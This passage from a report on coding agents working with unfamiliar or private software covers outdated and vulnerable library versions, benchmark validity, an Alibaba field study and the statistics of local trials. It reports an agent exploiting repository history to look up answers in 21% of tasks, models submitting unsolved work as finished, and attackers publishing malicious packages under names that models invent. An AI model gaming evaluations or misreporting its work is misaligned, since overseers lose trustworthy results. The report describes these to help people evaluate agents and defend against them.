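Wang and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The other was a list of suitable versions, prepared from a vulnerability database. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

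| Model | No help | Instruction | List of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |

The instruction barely helped because the models couldn't look anything up and evidently hadn't memorized which versions were vulnerable. The list also made far more programs work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's test pass rate on the second set of tasks rose from 7.3% to 45.9%, mainly because the packages could now be installed.

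A coding agent can avoid much of this problem by letting the package manager choose a version instead of choosing one from memory. For example, `pip install requests` normally selects the latest release that works with the installed version of Python. If the agent chooses an old version that won't install, it sees the error. But a vulnerable version usually installs and runs normally, so the agent needs to check it against a vulnerability database.

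### Invented packages and familiar tools

Models also recommend versions and packages that don't exist. In Wang and colleagues' test, about 11% of the library references in code with version labels did not match any published release. Most of these were plausible but unreleased version numbers. For instance, several models recommended version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, although that package's version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74.

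If an agent requests a version of a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can correct the mistake. An invented package name is more dangerous because, if models often suggest the same one, an attacker can publish a malicious package under it. The installation then succeeds and can run the attacker's code on the company's computer. The risk is greater with an agent that can run commands than with a model that only writes text. A company can reduce this risk by allowing agents to install only approved packages.

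A similar preference for the familiar may affect which languages and libraries an agent uses. When the agents in ProgramBench could choose a language, they wrote Python in more than a third of runs. That was often reasonable because the tests compared only the programs' output, but Python would be a poor choice for a compression tool that has to be fast. The chess experiments are clearer evidence of this preference, because some agents fell back on Python even though the developer had asked for another language.

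These examples don't show how often agents choose a popular tool when a less common one would suit the job better. A popular tool may also be the better choice because it is well maintained and more people know how to use it. A test would need tasks for which experts agreed in advance that a less common tool was better, and would have to let the agent choose.

### What remains when the agent can check

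An agent that can read the installed library and run its code should correct many outdated memories, especially when the old call causes an error. According to *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models remember version-specific functions, a model consults documentation or inspects an installed package only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An outdated memory may therefore go uncorrected if the old call still runs and the model hasn't learned that the function changed.

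This argument is plausible, but the benchmark tests models without tools, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail to check documentation. Vercel's experiment with Next.js offers some support, since the agent often didn't open the optional documentation.

Recent agents still have trouble with library upgrades. *Update from Hell* (2026) gives agents an hour to upgrade a project's libraries and repair whatever breaks, and lets them inspect files and run commands. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88 tasks in Copilot CLI, 84 in Claude Code and 79 in OpenCode, all well short of the total. Results varied more between models than between harnesses. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 solved 70 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 57.

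*SWE-Chain* (2026) has agents take packages through a series of releases, with each upgrade building on the last. On average, the agents implemented 44.8% of the new behaviour the tests required. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, implemented 60.8%. A round of fixes after the first attempt raised the average by only about five points, from 39.7%. The fixes mostly repaired fragile code and things the agents had broken, and did much less to add required behaviour the first attempt had missed.

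Neither benchmark measures how many failures came from agents remembering outdated interfaces. An agent that knew every interface perfectly could still fail, because an upgrade may require changes throughout a project and two libraries may need incompatible versions of a third. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

A company can make outdated code easier for an agent to notice. The project file can list the exact library versions and tell the agent to check the installed code before using a function that may have changed. Tests can also treat deprecation warnings as errors, which in Python takes one command-line option:

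```text
python -W error::DeprecationWarning -m pytest
```

This works only when the library issues such a warning. It wouldn't catch a leftover `.T` after the switch to `torch.linalg.svd`, because the new function works as intended. To catch that mistake, a test has to compare the program's results before and after the change, using a matrix where the transpose affects the result.

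## Whether scores on familiar software predict reliability in a new deployment

A company choosing a coding agent usually has little evidence besides public benchmark scores, and most of these measure work on familiar software. Such scores would have been a poor guide to performance in the experiments with esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting were 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug fixes in popular Python projects, but 88.4 points apart in the esoteric languages.

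### Six agents on four benchmarks

Sharma and colleagues compare their results with published scores for the same six agents on three common benchmarks. One of these, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 hard tasks in a computer terminal, including programming, security work and system administration. The last row of the table gives the correlation between each benchmark's scores and the esoteric-language scores, calculated from the rows above it.

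| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench | Esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 75.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 82.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 60.0 | 81.5 | 32.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 83.9 | 11.3 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.42 | |

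All three correlations are positive, so agents that did better on familiar work also tended to do better in the esoteric languages. Terminal-Bench has the highest correlation, perhaps because its tasks depend more on running commands and reacting to the results.

Six agents are too few to establish much more than that. The 95% confidence interval for the SWE-bench correlation runs from −0.24 to 0.97, and the Terminal-Bench interval from 0.16 to 0.98. These overlap so much that Terminal-Bench's apparent advantage could be due to chance. Leaving out Kimi alone raises the SWE-bench correlation from 0.71 to 0.88. On LiveCodeBench, five of the agents are within 3.2 points of each other, so the correlation depends heavily on the sixth, Haiku. The agents also aren't independent, since three come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

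It is also unclear whether the table's SWE-bench score for Kimi belongs to the model the study ran. The study's appendix lists that model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which is the name of an earlier Moonshot model than the one the score is for.

Small gaps on SWE-bench mean little. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 254 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 29.8 points, while the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified were only 8.8 points apart. Scores also vary by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an analysis of 60,000 runs in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The 1.4-point gap between Kimi and GPT-5.4 is therefore effectively a tie.

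Luck doesn't explain the 88.4-point gap, because Sharma and colleagues ran every agent three times in each language and no agent's total varied by more than two problems out of 80. But the esoteric languages may exaggerate the differences a company would see. Most Brainfuck problems require the same code for reading and printing numbers, so an agent that can't write it fails dozens of problems for one reason. A private library may have no single obstacle like this.

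### From public code to private code

SWE-Bench Pro offers a more realistic comparison because it has similar tasks from public projects and from startups' private code. By September 2026, eleven models on Scale AI's leaderboards had scores on both sets of tasks. All eleven scored lower on the private code, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.77.

Almost all of that correlation comes from the difference between the top four models and the other seven. It is close to zero among those seven. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% on public code and 23.8% on private code, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. The top four also ran in a newer harness on the private tasks, which may account for part of their lead.

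The size of the drop is also unreliable. GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public leaderboard and 14.9% on the private one, a drop of 26.9 points. When Scale AI first published the benchmark, it reported 23.1% and 14.9%, a drop of 8.2 points. The drop probably grew because Scale later reran the public tasks with looser limits on cost and turns but left the private score unchanged. If so, more than two-thirds of the 26.9-point drop has nothing to do with private code. The private tasks may also be harder, since Scale did not match them with public ones.

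Public scores can still help a company rule out weak agents, but they are much less useful for choosing between two that look similar. SWE-bench Verified has little room left to separate the best agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Claude Fable 5 already scores 95.0% on it.

### What each view predicts

The three views give a company different reasons to trust or distrust a public score.

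| View | Internal language | Private library | Old COBOL system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Far below public scores, and worst where the language resembles nothing public | The agent invents functions or uses public libraries instead | Weak, because little COBOL is public |
| In-session | Close to public scores if the agent has a manual and an interpreter | Close to public scores if it can read the source and run tests | Good if there is a safe copy to run |
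| Training-effort | Weak unless someone trains a model on it | Weak unless someone trains a model on it | Improves when developers train on COBOL |

The predictions differ most for an internal language with a good manual and a working interpreter. The language is in no model's training data, and no developer has trained a model to use it, so only the in-session view predicts that a strong agent will do well. The Brainfuck results support that view, at least for the best agents. For an old COBOL system, the training-effort view predicts that newer models will write better code, but a model could not learn from public or synthetic COBOL why one bank rounds interest differently for accounts opened before 1994.

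### Field evidence from Alibaba

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) is one of the few studies that test agents on a large company's own software. It gave agents 43 requests from Alibaba's development records, each with the repository as it stood before the change. The jobs were large, with accepted solutions changing a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files.

Experts checked a list of 750 acceptance criteria, about 17 per request. A judge model then read each agent's code and gave full credit for a criterion it met, half credit for one it partly met and none for one it missed:

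score = 100 × (sum of weight × credit) / (sum of weights)

A delivery counted as complete if it scored at least 95 and did not entirely miss any criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78.1, but completed only 6 of the 43 requests (14.0%). The other seven models in the main comparison averaged 52.1 to 68.8 and completed 2.3% to 9.3% of the requests.

Public scores poorly predicted the models' order on the Alibaba requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified but averaged 61.7 on them. Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6, whose developers report about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged 66.7 and 63.1. The standard errors were around four points, so the three models were roughly tied on the Alibaba requests despite Opus's lead of about eight points on SWE-bench Verified.

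It is harder to say how much of the trouble came from unfamiliar code. Unfinished features and missing connections to the rest of the system accounted for 72% of the lost credit. For example, an agent might write a correct handler for a new kind of order but never register it, so the program never calls it. The number of lines and files in a change had almost no relationship with the scores. How much of the request the agent had to infer mattered more. The eight models averaged 75.0 on requests where less than a quarter of the criteria were implicit, and 56.8 where more than half were.

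This looks more like unfamiliarity with the company's conventions and intentions than poor command of a programming language. But the same request might be just as hard to interpret in a well-known open-source project, and the study has no such comparison.

The complete-delivery rate also understates how useful the agents were. The accepted solutions, which averaged 98.35, came from conversations between Alibaba's developers and a coding agent, and 32 of the 43 requests include clarifications a developer gave along the way. So agents could do these jobs with a person to correct them, but usually left something out when working alone from the final request.

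Extra background barely helped. Fixed notes about the repository changed Qwen3.7-Max's average on 28 of the requests by between −1.5 and +0.7 points, depending on the notes. Documentation helped far more with ndonnx and Next.js, where the missing information was usually a function's name or parameters. At Alibaba the agents could already read the code, and general notes may not have included the details needed for a particular request.

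### Agents that ignore a company's own code

*‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by DesignVerse, a Bucharest startup. DesignVerse tested two widely used coding agents, which it does not name, on 15 private codebases in banking, aviation, defence and other sectors. The codebases are 15 to 20 years old, have more than a million lines each, and are mostly written in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

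The agents used the company's own components in 55% to 59% of tasks. In the others, they invented an interface or library, or chose a public one when an internal one existed. When DesignVerse repeated a task, the agents gave the same answer 61% to 69% of the time. DesignVerse's own system used the company's components in 92% of tasks and gave the same answer 97% of the time.

DesignVerse sells that system, so it benefits from making the problem look serious and its remedy look good. The comparison is also uneven, because DesignVerse's system ran on a different model and received relevant code and business documents before each call, while the two agents had the repository but no project rules or other guidance. Adding a short project file that lists the approved components takes almost no effort and might close much of the gap, but DesignVerse apparently didn't test that.

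The measures also don't show whether the programs worked. Two different answers to the same task may both be right, and a public date library may calculate a due date correctly even though a bank may have good reasons to forbid its use.

Even so, the result is plausible because it fits more controlled experiments, in which GPT-5.6 Luna often didn't open the library it was supposed to use and Vercel's agent often ignored optional documentation. The exposure view explains why an agent would try a public library first, but not why the agent failed to search a repository it could read. That failure is a matter of habit, which instructions can change.

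### Which features of a deployment matter most

A deployment is much more promising if the agent can run code safely and see when the result is wrong, because a strong agent can then make up for a good deal of missing documentation. When Sharma and colleagues limited agents to three local runs and one submission per problem, every agent scored lower than with unrestricted access, but their ranking stayed the same.

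Running code does little good if the available checks miss what matters. For example, a build can succeed even when a discount applies to the wrong customers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a project check after its last edit in 5 of 43 cases in its Alibaba runs and in 16 cases in Codex, but it completed no more requests in Codex.

Errors are hardest to catch when the software produces a believable result instead of stopping with a clear message, as with the Clojure decoders that worked on plain English text, or an old package that installs normally despite a known vulnerability. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes a further problem in COBOL systems, "broken-as-usual" behaviour that contradicts the original specification but has become part of how the system works. Test data often covers only a few ordinary situations, so companies may have to run the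 old and new versions side by side before they trust the replacement.

Source code and examples are the next most important, and they need to be easy to find because agents don't reliably look for them. Using a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one, as was done with Python and Brainfuck, helps in fewer cases, mainly with files that nobody edits by hand.

Two invented examples show why these features may matter more than rarity. An insurer lays out its letters in an internal language with no public code, but the insurer has an interpreter, 500 finished templates and an instant preview. It also calculates pensions with a COBOL program on a mainframe, with no test copy and no complete description of the rules. Models have been trained on far more COBOL than letter templates. A strong agent would still probably be safer with the letters, because it can look at the result and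 correct it, and because a misplaced address is easier to notice than a pension that is 2% too low.

### Choosing tasks for a local trial

A company can learn more from a trial on its own software than from any of these predictions. The best source of tasks is work its programmers have recently finished, because the agent's solution can be compared with the accepted one. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that improvement on one kind of coding task may not carry over to related ones, so the trial should include the kinds of work the agent will do.

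The trial should use real code, particularly for old systems. For *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), agents wrote COBOL and then deliberately degraded it to resemble old business programs. Experts with decades of experience still found the result too synthetic. It lacked COPY statements, for example, which real programs use constantly to bring in shared code. It also closed every `IF` with an explicit `END-IF`, whereas old programs often rely on a full stop:

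```text
IF BALANCE < 0
    MOVE "Y" TO OVERDRAWN
    ADD FEE TO CHARGES.
```

The full stop on the last line ends the `IF`. If a programmer adds another after `OVERDRAWN`, the program still compiles, but every customer now pays the fee. An agent that does well on tidy COBOL hasn't shown that it would notice the extra full stop.

Hidden tests should decide whether a task counts as solved, and someone who knows the software should write or check them. The accepted solution should pass these tests, and the unchanged program should fail them. Liu, Guan and colleagues used a grader that reads code without running it. They also used it to score fake solutions that had the expected names but empty functions, and it reassuringly gave these only 4 points out of 100.

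The agent must not be able to look up the answer. A user of mini-swe-agent, the harness behind some of Scale AI's results, reported that the SWE-Bench Pro workspaces contained each project's full version history, including the later fix. In 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the user found that the agent exploited this history 21% of the time. A company that builds tasks from its own repository should delete all history after each task's starting point.

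If a company can't run code outside production, it can have a model write a checklist for each task and score the agents' code against it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that such scores ranked 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified in nearly the same order as the tests did. However, that benchmark uses well-known projects, so a model may write worse checklists for private code.

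### What a score from the trial can establish

Suppose the agent solves 64 of 80 tasks. With n tasks, an observed success rate p, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, a standard formula gives the range of plausible long-run rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 80, the interval is about 70% to 87%, so the agent might fail on anywhere from one task in eight to nearly one in three. With 320 tasks at the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%, so four times as many tasks roughly halves the uncertainty. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and typical of later work. If half the tasks involve the same awkward function, the true uncertainty is greater.

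A perfect score on 60 tasks doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks in the long run has about a 4.6% chance of completing 60 tasks without a failure (0.95^60). At 1,000 tasks a month, a failure rate of nearly 5% would mean almost 50 failures. Showing with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tasks without a failure.

It also matters whether the agent detects its own failures. If, in the trial, it reported being stuck on 6 of the 16 unsolved tasks and declared the other 10 finished, the company would receive 74 apparently finished programs, of which 10, or 13.5%, would be wrong. Jarmak reports an experiment in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

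### Repeating each task

One attempt per task can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 64 tasks from one that has an 80% chance on each of the 80. Both average 80%, but three attempts would separate them:

| Agent | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 64 tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 99.2% | 51.2% |

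A company could give the first agent only the kinds of work it can do. The second would be useful if good tests could identify a correct attempt, but risky if the company used each result without checking it. At Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max's average score stayed between 65.4 and 66.7 over three runs, but the individual criteria it met varied a great deal. It met 68.4% of them at least once and only 33.2% every time.

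Repeating a test can also show that a result was lucky. Jarmak first found one agent configuration ahead of another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because of a 0.300 difference on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

If the agent attempts each of 80 tasks three times, the company should average the attempts at each task first and then calculate the uncertainty across the 80 averages. The attempts shouldn't be counted as 240 separate tasks, because repeating a task provides no information about the tasks that the company left out. Each attempt should start in a fresh workspace, unless the agent will keep its notes and helper code between jobs in normal use.

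### Measuring the cost of unfamiliarity

The company can't tell from an 80% score how many failures came from the unfamiliar tool unless it also tests the agent on a familiar version of each task. If the task is to write a shipping rule in an internal language, the agent can also write the rule in Python from the same description, and the company can test both with the same hidden inputs and outputs. The agent should do the two versions in separate sessions so that it can't copy from one to the other.

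A matched version is harder to make for a private library, but a programmer could build a small equivalent from public libraries, at least for functions that have public counterparts. For old systems, a matched version may be possible only for individual calculations.

Suppose the 80 pairs come out like this:

| | Solved in the internal language | Failed in the internal language |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python | 62 | 12 |
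| Failed in Python | 2 | 4 |

The agent solved 74 tasks in Python and 64 in the internal language, a gap of 12.5 points. Only the pairs with different results affect the gap. If b is the number solved only in Python and c the number solved only in the internal language, then:

gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 12, c = 2 and n = 80, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 21 points. Unfamiliarity very probably lowers performance here, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the effect is small or large.

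The agent solved 12 of the 16 tasks it had failed in the internal language when it could use Python, so better examples or a better manual for the internal language might help with those. It failed the other four in both languages, so those tasks may have unclear requirements or faulty tests, or may be too hard for the agent. Running the 80 tasks again with the new documentation would show how much of the gap between the two languages it closes.

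Jarmak recommends deciding before a trial what size of difference would change the decision, then checking whether the trial could detect it. If the results differ in about the same share of pairs as here, a trial needs around 86 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12.5-point gap, and about 550 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Few companies will build that many, so a local trial can reveal a serious weakness but will rarely show which of two closely matched agents is better.

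The result also applies only to the model and harness that the company tested. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31, 2026, less than three months after Sharma and colleagues reported near-perfect results for that combination. A company that keeps its tasks and hidden tests can rerun them each time its agent changes.
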